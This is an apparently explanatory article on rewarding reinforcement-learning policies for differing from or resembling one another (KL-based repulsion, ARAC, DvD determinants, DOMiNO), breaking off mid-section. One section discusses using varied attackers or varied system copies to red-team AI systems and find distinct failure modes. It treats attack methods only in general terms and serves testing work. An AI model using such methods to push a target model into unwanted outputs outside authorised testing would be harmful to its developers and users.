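# Training policies to differ from or resemble one another, and its use for finding varied AI failures

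## What it means to reward a policy for being different or alike

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that reflects how well it is doing. Engineers use the method to teach simulated robots to walk, and AI companies use it in the later stages of training language models. Usually the result is one trained agent, but some researchers train several together and make part of each agent's reward depend on the others. An agent then earns more for behaving differently from the others or, in some designs, for behaving like them. The usual aim is a set of agents that all do the same job in different ways. This matters to people who test AI systems for faults, because they want to find many kinds of fault, and an automated search can easily keep finding the same kind.

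A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. In practice it is nearly always a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. The agent receives rewards step by step, and training aims to raise their sum over a whole run, called the return. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Shitanda, Omura and colleagues, 2026) defines the return from the start of a run as $R_0 = \sum_k \gamma^k r(s_k, a_k)$, where $r(s_k, a_k)$ is the reward for taking action $a_k$ in state $s_k$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

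A policy gradient method lets the agent act for a while, estimates how much better each action turned out than the policy's average from that state (the advantage, $\hat{A}$), and shifts the network's weights $\theta$ to make better-than-average actions more probable. The most common estimate of the direction for this shift is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat{A}$ over the collected steps. Repeating the update many times on the same data often wrecks the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed a remedy, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its probability when the agent collected the data, and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set band. With the band at 20 per cent, making a good action more than 1.2 times as probable as before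 does not improve the training objective any further. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result 1, this version averaged 0.82. The version without any such limit averaged −0.39, largely because of a disastrous result on one task. PPO is still the most widely used method among those that learn from fresh data collected by the current policy, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026).

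### Why ordinary training finds one way

This procedure does not require more than one solution. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, were early to complain that standard methods master one way of doing a task even when several are nearly as good. In an example from *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid can move forward by walking, hopping or dragging itself along. Training will typically settle on one of these.

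A toy example shows why. An agent starts in the centre of a room seven squares wide and three deep, with an exit at each end of the middle row. It can step to any neighbouring square, including diagonally, and earns 1 for leaving by either exit and nothing if time runs out. If, early in training, it leaves by the left exit in 40 per cent of runs, by the right exit in 30 per cent, and fails in the rest, its average return is 0.7, so leaving by either exit earns 0.3 more than average.

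Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derived what an idealised learner does next. The logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

$$p_L A_L - p_R A_R,$$

which here is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.03. The number is positive, so left gains on right although both pay the same. The agent goes left more often, and training therefore reinforces going left more often.

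Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse onto one outcome inevitable, but their formula seems to support a weaker claim when the exits give exactly the same reward. The advantage of either exit equals the share of runs that fail, so the pull towards the left exit weakens as the agent stops failing, and the split widens more and more slowly. Chance can still complete the collapse, since an agent learns only from the runs it happens to make. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows that as a solution becomes rare, both its probability of appearing in the training data and its expected contribution to the next update approach zero, after which the solution seldom comes back.

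They also measured the effect in language models, using problems with several correct answers and a program that checks both whether an answer is right and which solution it represents. In 14 of 15 comparisons, reinforcement learning narrowed the spread of correct solutions from a three-billion-parameter model, an effect called mode collapse. The number of programming problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22 under one training method. Asking a model the same question again does little to restore variety. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, coloured graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at a problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings.

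The simplest remedy is to train several policies independently, from different random seeds, and hope they differ. This can work. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that the pooled answers of two independent models covered more solutions than either model's alone, because the two had collapsed onto different answers. But it relies on luck. If the layout of the room leads 90 per cent of training runs to the left exit, ten independent runs will all go left about a third of the time. Any method that rewards difference ought to beat this baseline with the same number of policies.

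### Paying for difference

The general form of such a payment is short:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, r_{\text{div}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{div}}$, the diversity reward, increases as a policy's behaviour becomes more different from that of the others, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. A positive $\lambda$ produces repulsion, a negative $\lambda$ produces attraction, and setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary training. *Attraction-Repulsion Actor-Critic for Continuous Control Reinforcement Learning* (Doan, Mazoure and colleagues, 2019) uses a signed coefficient in the same way, but applies it to a term in the training objective rather than to the reward at each step.

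In the room, both exits pay 1, so a small bonus is enough to decide between them. If one agent already leaves by the left and a second earns an extra 0.2 for using the other exit, the right exit is worth 1.2 to the second agent and the left exit 1. Had the right exit paid only 0.7, the bonus would have raised it to 0.9, and the second agent would still do better going left. The bonus depends on what the other agents currently do, so each agent's reward changes as the others learn.

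Attraction can be useful even when the goal is variety. Shitanda and colleagues train a leading policy for robot control partly on the experience of several followers. Experience from a follower that behaves very differently is of little use to the leader and can destabilise its learning, so the researchers train the followers to behave more like the leader. They also reward each policy when a classifier can identify it from its states and actions, which keeps the followers from becoming too similar to one another.

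The reward $r_{\text{div}}$ has to compare the policies' behaviour rather than their networks' weights, because very different weights can compute the same behaviour. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) explains that the units in a hidden layer are interchangeable, so swapping two of them and adjusting the next layer to match leaves the network's output unchanged. The PPO experiments above used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and reordering those units gives more than $10^{178}$ arrangements of the weights for a single policy. An agent rewarded for distance in weights could earn that reward by reordering its units while still leaving by the left exit.

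### Different in what?

Researchers have given four main answers, and the room example shows how they differ. Suppose three policies each take three steps and earn a reward of 1. The first walks straight to the left exit. The second also leaves by the left exit, but steps up a row at the start and back down at the end. The third walks straight to the right exit. Most people would call the first two near-copies and the third different.

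| What the measure compares | Direct left and detour left | Direct left and right |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities at the start | Nothing in common | Nothing in common |
| Squares visited | Half in common | A quarter in common |
| Whole trajectories, average gap | 0.5 squares | 3 squares |
| Effect on a partner holding the left door open | Same | Opposite |

**Action probabilities** can be compared between two policies in the same state, often with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. At the starting square, the direct-left policy steps left, the detour policy steps diagonally and the right-going policy steps right. Every pair differs completely there, so the measure does not distinguish a detour from a different destination. It may also count differences in states that a policy never reaches. For example, the right-going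 policy assigns probabilities to actions on the left-hand squares but never visits them.

**States visited.** This approach compares occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and, in some versions, which action it takes there. It does better in a small room. But if each exit is fifty steps away, the direct and detour policies share 2 of 51 squares, while the direct-left and right-going policies share 1 of 51. The two pairs then look almost equally different, because the measure counts only overlap, not how close the visited squares are. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection and proposes measuring how far apart the visited states are.

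*Behaviorally Diverse Traffic Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares the whole trajectories of simulated cars by averaging the distance between two vehicles' positions at matching moments. By this measure, the detour in the large room is about one square from the direct route and the right-going path is fifty squares from it, which agrees with common sense. But differences in timing can distort the result. An agent that stands still for ten steps before taking the direct route comes out about nine squares away from one that takes it immediately.

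Policies can be compared by their **effect on a partner or target**. Suppose two policies leave a building by the left door and a third leaves by the right. A partner who has learned to hold the left door open helps the first two but not the third. Cross-play, in which agents play with partners from other teams, measures this kind of difference. The result depends on which partner or target is used. If the building's logging system fails to record anyone who leaves without a badge, leaving without one by either door exposes the same fault, so for someone testing that system the left and right policies are alike.

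With more than two policies, the distances between pairs have to be combined into one score. If they are simply added up, one outlier can supply all the difference while the rest stay alike, a problem that *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (2024) describes. If nine agents in the small room go directly left and one goes right, the trajectory gaps add up to 27 squares, although 36 of the 45 pairs are identical. Scoring by the smallest gap prevents this, but because the room has only two exits, most of the ten agents would then have to differ through detours and delays.

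### Together or in turn, and at what cost to the task

A population can learn all at once or one policy at a time. If ten policies train together, each pair must stay far enough apart, which makes 45 conditions to satisfy while all the policies are still changing. Training in turn freezes each finished policy and requires the next to differ from those already frozen, so no policy faces more than nine conditions. In the room example, the first agent settles on one exit, and the second then finds that exit less attractive. Fu and colleagues note that training in turn takes more wall-clock time, but it needs less computing hardware at any moment and doesn't require choosing the number of policies in advance. However, an early policy can't change to make room for a later one.

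Under the weighted sum above, the diversity reward can overwhelm the task. If others already use both exits, a new agent that stands in a far corner forgoes the reward of 1, but its total reward is still higher if its bonus for being different exceeds 1. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, use a constraint instead. They make the policies as different as possible, provided that each earns at least a fixed fraction of the best achievable return. At a fraction of 0.9, every agent in the room must get out in at least nine runs out of ten. When they tried fixed weights on a simulated walker, the policies jumped from varied but incompetent to competent but alike, with little in between.

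Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object to all diversity rewards because any added reward changes what the agents are learning to do, may lower their performance on the original task, and can need retuning for each new task. For agents working in a team, they instead build a chosen amount of difference into the networks and leave the reward unchanged. This avoids the conflict between diversity and task rewards, but someone still has to choose how much difference to require and how to measure it.

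### Many failures or many kinds of failure

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. The term is used loosely in AI, as *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out, but to many people it means trying to make a language model produce outputs that its developers do not want. Testers vary their prompts until one produces such an output. Stress-testing is the broader practice of searching for conditions that make a system fail, such as an awkward combination of traffic and weather for a self-driving car. Nobody can guarantee that a complex system in the physical world is safe in every situation, and Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* says that much of the value of testing comes from engineers working out what caused the failures and fixing it in the next version.

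The number of failures a test finds is a poor guide to its worth, because many of them may have the same cause. A failure case is a single run or prompt on which the system failed. A failure mode is a kind of failure with a common cause. Suppose a car does not recognise pedestrians at dusk. Fifty simulated collisions at dusk, each with a different coat or street corner, are fifty cases of one mode, and one repair may fix them all. Five collisions with five separate causes, one of them the dusk fault, give the engineers five things to repair, four of which the dusk search would have missed. Extra cases of the same mode still show how far a fault extends and whether the repair holds, but their value drops off quickly.

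The usual scores don't measure variety. An attacker that repeats one working trick fifty times gets a perfect attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that make the target fail. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the same problem for mode collapse in general. Each output of a collapsed model can score well by itself, and the loss of variety is visible only when someone looks at the outputs together. Judging variety requires deciding which cases share a cause. d'Aliberti and colleagues could leave that decision to a program because they chose problems that allowed it. Chatbot testers rarely have such a program and must rely on human judgement or another model's.

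Rewards for difference could be used in testing in two ways. A tester can train varied attackers against a fixed system, rewarding each for finding failures that the others have not found. Or a developer can train varied copies of the system itself and run the same tests on each. Varied copies could be useful because, as Fu and colleagues observed, policies with similar rewards may behave very differently. If a tester blocks the left exit of a room, an agent that always goes left gets stuck, while one that goes right is unaffected. A tester who had only the copy that goes right would pass the system, even though the next training run might produce one that goes left.

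Varied attackers need to differ in their effect on the target, because ten differently worded prompts that exploit the same weakness count as one finding. It hardly matters whether the attackers are good at anything else. Competence matters much more for varied copies, because if the pressure to differ has made a copy bad at its job, its failures reveal little about the system the developer plans to release. Even a competent copy is informative only to the extent that ordinary training might have produced something like it.

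## Pushing and pulling policies by their action probabilities

Early work on repulsion aimed to produce one agent with a high return and had little to do with testing. A single agent often gets stuck on a mediocre solution, so researchers trained several agents and pushed their policies apart, hoping they would search more widely. Their experiments therefore measure return much more carefully than whether the agents ended up behaving differently.

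### Repulsion between weights

Liu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2017), in *Stein Variational Policy Gradient*, trained 16 policies together and pushed their weights apart. Each policy's weights $\theta_i$ change at every step by

$$\Delta\theta_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\frac{k_{ij}}{\alpha}\,g_j + \nabla_{\theta_j}k_{ij}\right],$$

where $g_j$ is the direction of change in policy $j$'s weights that raises its expected return fastest, and $k_{ij}$ is a similarity score that equals 1 when policies $i$ and $j$ have identical weights and falls towards 0 as their weights move apart. The first term raises the return, and each policy borrows improvements from policies with similar weights. The second term pushes it away from those same neighbours. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the balance. At 100 the policies repelled each other too strongly to settle on anything good, near 0 they behaved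 like independently trained ones, and 10 worked best.

The benefit depended on the underlying learning algorithm. With a basic policy gradient, the best of the 16 repelled policies scored −320 at balancing a double pendulum, against −797 for the best of 16 independent ones. With a stronger algorithm, the scores were almost equal, at −245 and −257, but the repelled policies needed only about a third as much training. Liu and colleagues also mapped the states that the best four policies of each kind visited. The repelled policies covered different regions, while three of the four independent ones appeared to cover similar regions. This is suggestive, but they caution that flattening the states into two dimensions can create patterns that aren't there.

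However, the distance between two policies' weights is a poor guide to how differently they behave. *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* (2018) kept the Stein method but computed the similarity score from the policies' behaviour rather than their weights. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) still uses the original version, applying it to the weights of robot policies.

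### KL divergence and the sign of its coefficient

Most of the work that followed compared action probabilities. In a given state $s$, the KL divergence of policy $\pi$ from policy $\pi'$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s) - \log \pi'(a\mid s)\big].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over actions drawn from $\pi$, of the log of the ratio between each action's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under $\pi'$. If $\pi$ goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while $\pi'$ chooses each with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so KL is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero only when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities, and it has no upper limit.

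Hong, Shann and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such a measure to train a single agent to differ from its own earlier policies. They took the ordinary training loss and subtracted a multiple of the distance between the current policy and recent versions of it. Because training lowers the loss, it pushes the agent away from its earlier behavior.

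Their clearest test was a grid of 200 by 200 squares with a single reward of 1 in the far corner. In the final episodes, the repelled agent found the reward every time, while a standard agent never did. When they scattered decoy rewards of 0.001 across the middle, the repelled agent averaged 0.21, against 0.01 for the standard one. Repulsion helped the agent get past the decoys, but it still missed the corner in most episodes.

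Doan and colleagues extended the idea to a population in Attraction-Repulsion Actor-Critic, or ARAC. They added this term to each agent's loss:

$$L_{AR} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi')\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi'$ an earlier policy from an archive. Suppose the divergence is 0.37. With $\beta = 1$ the term is −0.37, and raising the divergence to 0.5 lowers the term to −0.5, so training drives the two policies apart. With $\beta = -1$ the term is +0.37, and the way to lower it is to make the policies more alike. A positive $\beta$ therefore repels and a negative one attracts.

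### How ARAC trains its population

ARAC has five agents, each with its own policy, and one shared critic, a network that estimates the return to expect after taking a given action in a given state. The agents act in the environment, and their experience improves the critic. Each agent then shifts its policy towards actions for which the critic estimates high returns, while $L_{AR}$ pushes the policy away from some archived policies or pulls it towards others. ARAC ranks the agents by return, treats the best two as elites, and repeats the cycle.

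Sharing a critic spreads what one agent discovers to the other four. But all five then learn from the same estimates of which actions are good, which by itself would tend to make them alike, so the repulsion has to counteract this.

Doan and colleagues divided the archive into low-return and high-return clusters, so an agent can encounter both behaviour worth avoiding and behaviour worth copying. The value of $\beta$ determines whether the agent avoids or copies an archived policy. They took two rules for setting $\beta$ from Hong and colleagues. Both rules use $x$, which scores the archived policy's return from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The "reactive" rule sets $\beta = 1 - x$, so an agent moves away from bad policies and ignores the best. The "proactive" rule should also draw it towards good ones.

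Hong and colleagues define the proactive rule as $-(2x - 1)$, which falls from 1 to −1. In ARAC, Doan and colleagues print a bracket in a different place, which gives $-2(x - 1)$. This falls from 2 to 0, so the rule as printed never attracts.

| Archived policy | Reactive | Proactive, Hong and colleagues | Proactive, as printed for ARAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst return | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
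| Best return | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The text of the ARAC article describes attraction to good policies, so the printed formula is probably a misprint. If the code followed it, though, the "proactive" experiments would have tested stronger repulsion and no attraction, because $-2(x-1)$ is twice the reactive rule.

Both rules depend only on how good the archived policy is, not on how far away it already is. Later methods apply attraction only beyond a chosen distance. Shitanda and colleagues, who keep followers close to a leader for the leader's benefit, tracked the KL divergence between the followers and the leader on simulated robot-hand tasks. On two tasks where their method clearly beat the earlier SAPG method, several of SAPG's followers had drifted far from the leader and were hindering its learning. On a third task, SAPG's followers had not drifted noticeably, and the two methods performed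 about equally well.

### Raising the divergence without new behaviour

A robot's actions are usually continuous quantities, such as the force at each joint. The policy typically outputs a Gaussian distribution for each, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and draws the action from it. For two Gaussians with the same spread, the KL divergence is

$$\frac{(\mu - \mu')^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

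This divergence can become large for reasons that have little to do with behaviour. If two policies' mean forces differ by 0.2 and each has a standard deviation of 0.2, their divergence is 0.5. If both cut the standard deviation to 0.02, the divergence rises to 50, though the average force each robot applies stays the same. Moving the means apart can also raise the divergence without changing behaviour. If a motor can't exert a force above 1, policies with means of 3 and 6 both drive it at full power, yet the divergence between them is large.

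Peng, Sun and Zhou (2020), in *Non-local Policy Optimization via Diversity-regularized Collaborative Exploration*, trained teams of agents on each other's experience and rewarded each agent for choosing different average actions from its teammates. When they kept this reward but stopped sharing experience, the agents' action distributions became extremely narrow and moved far apart. The greater distance increased the diversity reward, which pushed the agents even further apart, and learning collapsed.

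Doan and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the form of the policy. They used normalizing flows, which draw a number from a Gaussian and pass it through a series of reversible functions, so the resulting distribution need not be bell-shaped and can have several peaks. When they computed attraction and repulsion, they held the means of the starting Gaussians fixed. An agent therefore can't increase the repulsion term just by moving its Gaussian away from another agent's, and the difference has to come from how the flow reshapes the distribution. But this does not seem to rule out empty differences altogether, because a flow can also squeeze probability into a narrow region.

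Peng and colleagues limited the diversity pressure directly. They computed one weight update to improve task performance and another to increase diversity, moved the weights in a direction between the two, and capped the diversity update's contribution at the size of the task update's. Hedayatian and colleagues later also capped the overall diversity pressure in their version of population repulsion for PPO.

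With the cap in place, a team of five beat PPO on four of five simulated robots. In the component tests, sharing experience alone produced a considerable gain, and adding repulsion improved on it by relatively little. Performance was highest with seven agents and fell with ten. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to some agents in a large team finding behaviours that are different but weak, which harms the training of the rest.

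### What ARAC's returns show

Doan and colleagues tested ARAC on walking and running tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and compared its return with those of other algorithms, including soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method that rewards an agent for keeping its actions somewhat random as well as for doing the task. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a plane, ARAC scored lower than SAC (10,264 against 11,900). But on a humanoid from the rllab toolkit, it scored much higher than a baseline (about 14,230 against 1,963).

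The humanoid result calls for caution. Performance varied widely, with a spread of ±7,251, about half the score itself. Elsewhere in the article, Doan and colleagues list a score of 4,117 for ARAC on the same task. With that score, ARAC would still beat the baseline, but by a factor of about two instead of seven.

It is also hard to tell how much of any gain over SAC comes from repulsion, because ARAC adds normalizing flows as well as a population. Mazoure, Doan and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging exploration in off-policy algorithms via normalizing flows*, had found that flows alone significantly improve SAC, sometimes with as few as 5.5 per cent of its parameters. A fairer test of repulsion would compare ARAC with five flow-based agents that share a critic and have $\beta$ set to zero.

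Even a clear win would be evidence only about exploration. If one agent out of five learns to run fast, the population has succeeded by this standard, whether the other four run in the same way, run differently or fall over. A high return suggests that the search escaped a poor solution, but a tester can't use it to judge whether the search found several good ones.

### Cycling and duplicates

In *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) raised two objections to methods that reward each policy for its average distance from the others. One was that the policies can cycle between behaviors. If two agents both leave a room by the left exit, each would earn a bonus by using the right exit, so both switch. The same bonus then rewards them for switching back, and neither agent gets good at either route.

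They saw something like this in NSR-ES, an earlier method that rewards average distance. It failed to train on four standard robot tasks, often doing well at first and then losing successful behaviour as it moved towards novelty. Their own method, Diversity via Determinants (DvD), did almost as well on these tasks as training for return alone. DvD can turn its diversity term off, which NSR-ES can't, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. With its diversity weight fixed at 0.5, DvD still performed strongly, though worse than with the adjustable weight. This suggests that measuring the diversity of the population as a whole also helps.

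The other objection was that an average distance, like a sum, can stay high when some policies in a population are redundant. Suppose each policy's behaviour is a single number between 0 and 1, such as how far it turns the wheel at a junction. Three policies at 0, 0.5 and 1 have gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.67. If the middle policy moves to 0, it becomes identical to the first, and the population has only two distinct behaviours. The gaps are then 0, 1 and 1, which still average 0.67.

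DvD replaces the average with a determinant. It describes each policy by the actions it takes in a sample of states, 20 of them in many of the experiments, and gives every pair a similarity

$$k_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert^2}{2l^2}\right),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the list of actions for policy $i$, and $l$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical policies have a similarity of 1. The similarities form a square table, or matrix, whose determinant is the diversity score. For three policies, the appendix to *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* writes it out as

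$$1 - k_{12}^2 - k_{13}^2 - k_{23}^2 + 2k_{12}k_{13}k_{23}.$$

With $l = 0.5$, the policies at 0, 0.5 and 1 have pairwise similarities of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.14, and the determinant is 0.35. When the first two policies are identical, $k_{12} = 1$ and $k_{13} = k_{23} = 0.14$. The formula becomes $1 - 1 - 0.14^2 - 0.14^2 + 2(0.14)^2$, which is exactly zero. This is because the determinant measures the volume that the policies span, and a duplicate adds no new direction.

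Average distance can even favour a duplicate. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe a small maze with five optimal policies, which lie at the corners and centre of a square with sides of length 2. The pairwise distances add up to 19.3. Replacing the central policy with a second copy of a corner one raises the total to 20.5, while the determinant drops to zero.

The determinant also lies between 0 and 1, so agents can't increase their bonus without limit by moving further apart, whereas with KL they can. Parker-Holder and colleagues use this bound to prove that, under certain conditions, the best possible population consists entirely of distinct optimal policies. Suppose a task has at least as many optimal policies as the population has members, and any other policy loses more than some amount $\Delta$ of return. If the weight on diversity is smaller than $\Delta$, the whole diversity bonus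 can't make up for even one inferior policy, so every member must be optimal. The members must also be distinct, because a duplicate would reduce the bonus to zero.

"Distinct" here means only that the policies act differently in at least one state, so a small detour to the same exit is enough to make two policies distinct. The determinant rewards larger differences, but it measures them in actions, so it has the same weakness as comparing action probabilities.

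### Does the determinant find different behaviours?

DvD's best-known result is also about return. A simulated humanoid can score about 5,000 by standing still, because it earns 5 points for every step it stays up. After a million steps of training, the median best score was 6,091 with DvD, 5,654 for five agents with no diversity term, and 5,727 for one agent. DvD's gain of 437 points over the five agents with no diversity term isolates the effect of repulsion better than ARAC's comparison with SAC does.

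Parker-Holder and colleagues also checked for different behaviours using a standard other than their own measure. They rewarded simulated robots for running both forwards and backwards, trained three policies, and scored the population separately in each direction. With DvD, the population learned both directions on both robots they tried. With ordinary training, one of the robots, the cheetah, quickly learned to run backwards and then did badly at running forwards. This is fairly direct evidence that the determinant can produce behaviours that matter to the task, although they designed the task to have exactly two clearly separated solutions. Performance on the cheetah got worse when they increased the population from three to five.

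DvD also treats diversity as a means to higher return. During training it switches the diversity weight between 0 and 0.5, favouring whichever setting has more often been followed by a rise in return. If one good solution is easy to improve, DvD may therefore favour 0, which removes the reward for finding others. This suits someone who wants a fast humanoid, but a tester who wants many kinds of failure would need a different rule.

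Another way to penalise duplicates is to average the logarithm of the distance between actions. *Learning Intractable Multimodal Policies with Reparameterization and Diversity Regularization* (2025) does this for actions drawn from a single policy, after finding that the plain average overstates their diversity. In the steering example, this amounts to using the geometric mean of the gaps, which is 0.63 for the three separate policies and zero when two coincide.

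*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) applies the determinant, previously used with robots, to numerical representations of a language model's answers. The reason is the same as in DvD: answers that form a few tight, widely separated clusters can still have a high average distance.

However, a determinant of zero gives the whole group the same score and doesn't identify which member is redundant. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) instead credits each attempt at a task with the determinant including that attempt divided by the determinant without it. It first adds 0.0001 to the diagonal of the matrix to avoid dividing by zero. In the steering example with two duplicates, this method gives each duplicate a credit of about 0.0002 and the third policy about 0.98.

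## Setting a preferred distance between policies

The determinant penalises duplicates, but it gives no direct way to set how far apart policies should be, and it still compares the actions they choose instead of where those actions lead. DOMiNO, which Zahavy and colleagues developed at DeepMind, compares policies by the states they visit. One version also pushes a policy away from its nearest neighbour when the two are closer than a chosen distance, and pulls it back when they are further apart. Every policy must also keep most of the best achievable return, which is why the method is called Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality.

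### Describing a policy by where it goes

The occupancy measure $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Another version gives later steps less weight, as the discounted return does. In the seven-by-three room, an agent that walks straight to the left exit spends a quarter of its time on each of four squares.

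A simulated robot has far too many states to list. DOMiNO therefore describes each state and action by a set of measurements, the features $\phi(s,a)$, and averages them over everything the policy does:

$$\psi_\pi = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

These averages are the policy's expected features. For the robots in the DOMiNO experiments, the features were the positions and velocities of the joints.

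In the room, the features could be the agent's horizontal and vertical position relative to the starting square. The direct-left policy has horizontal positions 0, −1, −2 and −3, which average −1.5, so its $\psi$ is (−1.5, 0). The right-going policy has (1.5, 0), and the policy that leaves by the left exit after a small detour has (−1.5, 0.5). The two left-going policies are 0.5 apart, while the direct-left and right-going policies are 3 apart, which fits the common-sense view that the two left-going policies are more alike.

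But averaging loses information. A policy that goes left in half its runs and right in the other half has expected features of (0, 0), the same as one that never leaves the centre. Timing also affects the distance. A policy that waits eight steps and then walks straight to the left exit has expected features of (−0.5, 0). It is 1 away from the direct-left policy, so the wait counts for twice as much as the detour.

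### Why a gradient can serve as a reward

A policy's average reward per step depends on its occupancy measure in a very simple way:

$$J_\pi = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a).$$

This sum is linear, so $r(s,a)$ is the rate at which the total rises as the policy spends more of its time on that state and action. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses these rates to search for the policy with the highest total.

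A diversity score is usually not linear in the occupancy measure. But for a small change from $d$ to $d'$, any smooth score $F$ is approximately

$$F(d') \approx F(d) + \sum_{s,a}\frac{\partial F}{\partial d(s,a)}\,\big[d'(s,a) - d(s,a)\big].$$

Since $d$ is the current occupancy measure, the only part that the new policy can affect is the sum of $\partial F/\partial d(s,a)$ times $d'(s,a)$. This has the same form as $J_\pi$, with the derivative in place of the reward. An ordinary algorithm that receives

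$$r_d(s,a) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial d(s,a)}$$

as its reward will therefore raise the diversity score, provided it changes the policy only a little at a time. The derivative then has a new value, and the program has to recompute the reward.

DvD needs a description of behaviour that it can differentiate with respect to the network's weights. A list of chosen actions meets that requirement, but the states a policy reaches usually do not, because they also depend on the environment, for which there is usually no such derivative. Expressing diversity as a reward avoids this problem, because the agent can learn from it by trial and error, as it does from any other reward.

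The idea comes from earlier theory in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021), which showed that some goals require a reward that keeps changing. For any fixed reward, there is an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Covering all the states as evenly as possible can require random choices, in which case no fixed reward can single out the policies that do it. The paper also proved that a changing reward is enough when the goal is to minimise a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the occupancy measure. If the learning algorithm is good enough, the average occupancy over $K$ rounds approaches the best possible one, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

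### Imitation with the sign reversed

With two policies, a natural diversity score is half the squared distance between their expected features, $\tfrac12\lVert\psi_1-\psi_2\rVert^2$. Spending more time on a state and action shifts $\psi_1$ in proportion to $\phi(s,a)$, so the derivative for the first policy is

$$r_1(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi_1 - \psi_2).$$

Suppose that early in training one agent tends slightly left, with an average horizontal position of −0.5, and the other slightly right, with 0.5. The difference is −1, so the first agent earns −3 × −1 = 3 on the square at the left exit and −3 on the square at the right exit, which pushes it further left. By the time the averages reach −1.5 and 1.5, the difference is −3 and the left exit square is worth 9. The push gets stronger as the policies separate, but it vanishes if they have the same expected features, so some chance difference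 has to start the separation.

Abbeel and Ng derived this reward in 2004 with the opposite sign. They wanted an agent to imitate an expert, so they rewarded it for bringing its expected features closer to the expert's. Reversing the sign rewards the agent for moving its expected features further away.

For a larger population, DOMiNO uses each policy's distance to its nearest neighbour:

$$\max\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j\neq i}\lVert\psi_i-\psi_j\rVert^2, \qquad r_i(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi_i-\psi_{j^*}),$$

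where $j^*$ is the policy closest to $i$. As with the determinant, a distant outlier can't hide a pair of duplicates. The reward is a slight simplification of the true derivative. When policy $i$ moves, it can also change the scores of other policies that have $i$ as their nearest neighbour, and the formula leaves this out.

### A force that changes direction

Nothing in this reward tells a policy when it is different enough. The second version of DOMiNO adds an attractive term. If $\ell_i$ is the distance from policy $i$ to its nearest neighbour and $\ell_0$ is the preferred distance, the policies maximise

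$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(0.5\,\ell_i^2 - 0.2\,\frac{\ell_i^5}{\ell_0^3}\right).$$

The derivative of each term with respect to $\ell_i$ is $\ell_i - \ell_i^4/\ell_0^3$, or $\ell_i\,[1-(\ell_i/\ell_0)^3]$. The new reward is therefore the repulsive reward multiplied by a factor:

$$r_i(s,a) = \left(1-\left(\frac{\ell_i}{\ell_0}\right)^3\right)\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi_i-\psi_{j^*}).$$

With a preferred distance of 2, the factor works out as follows.

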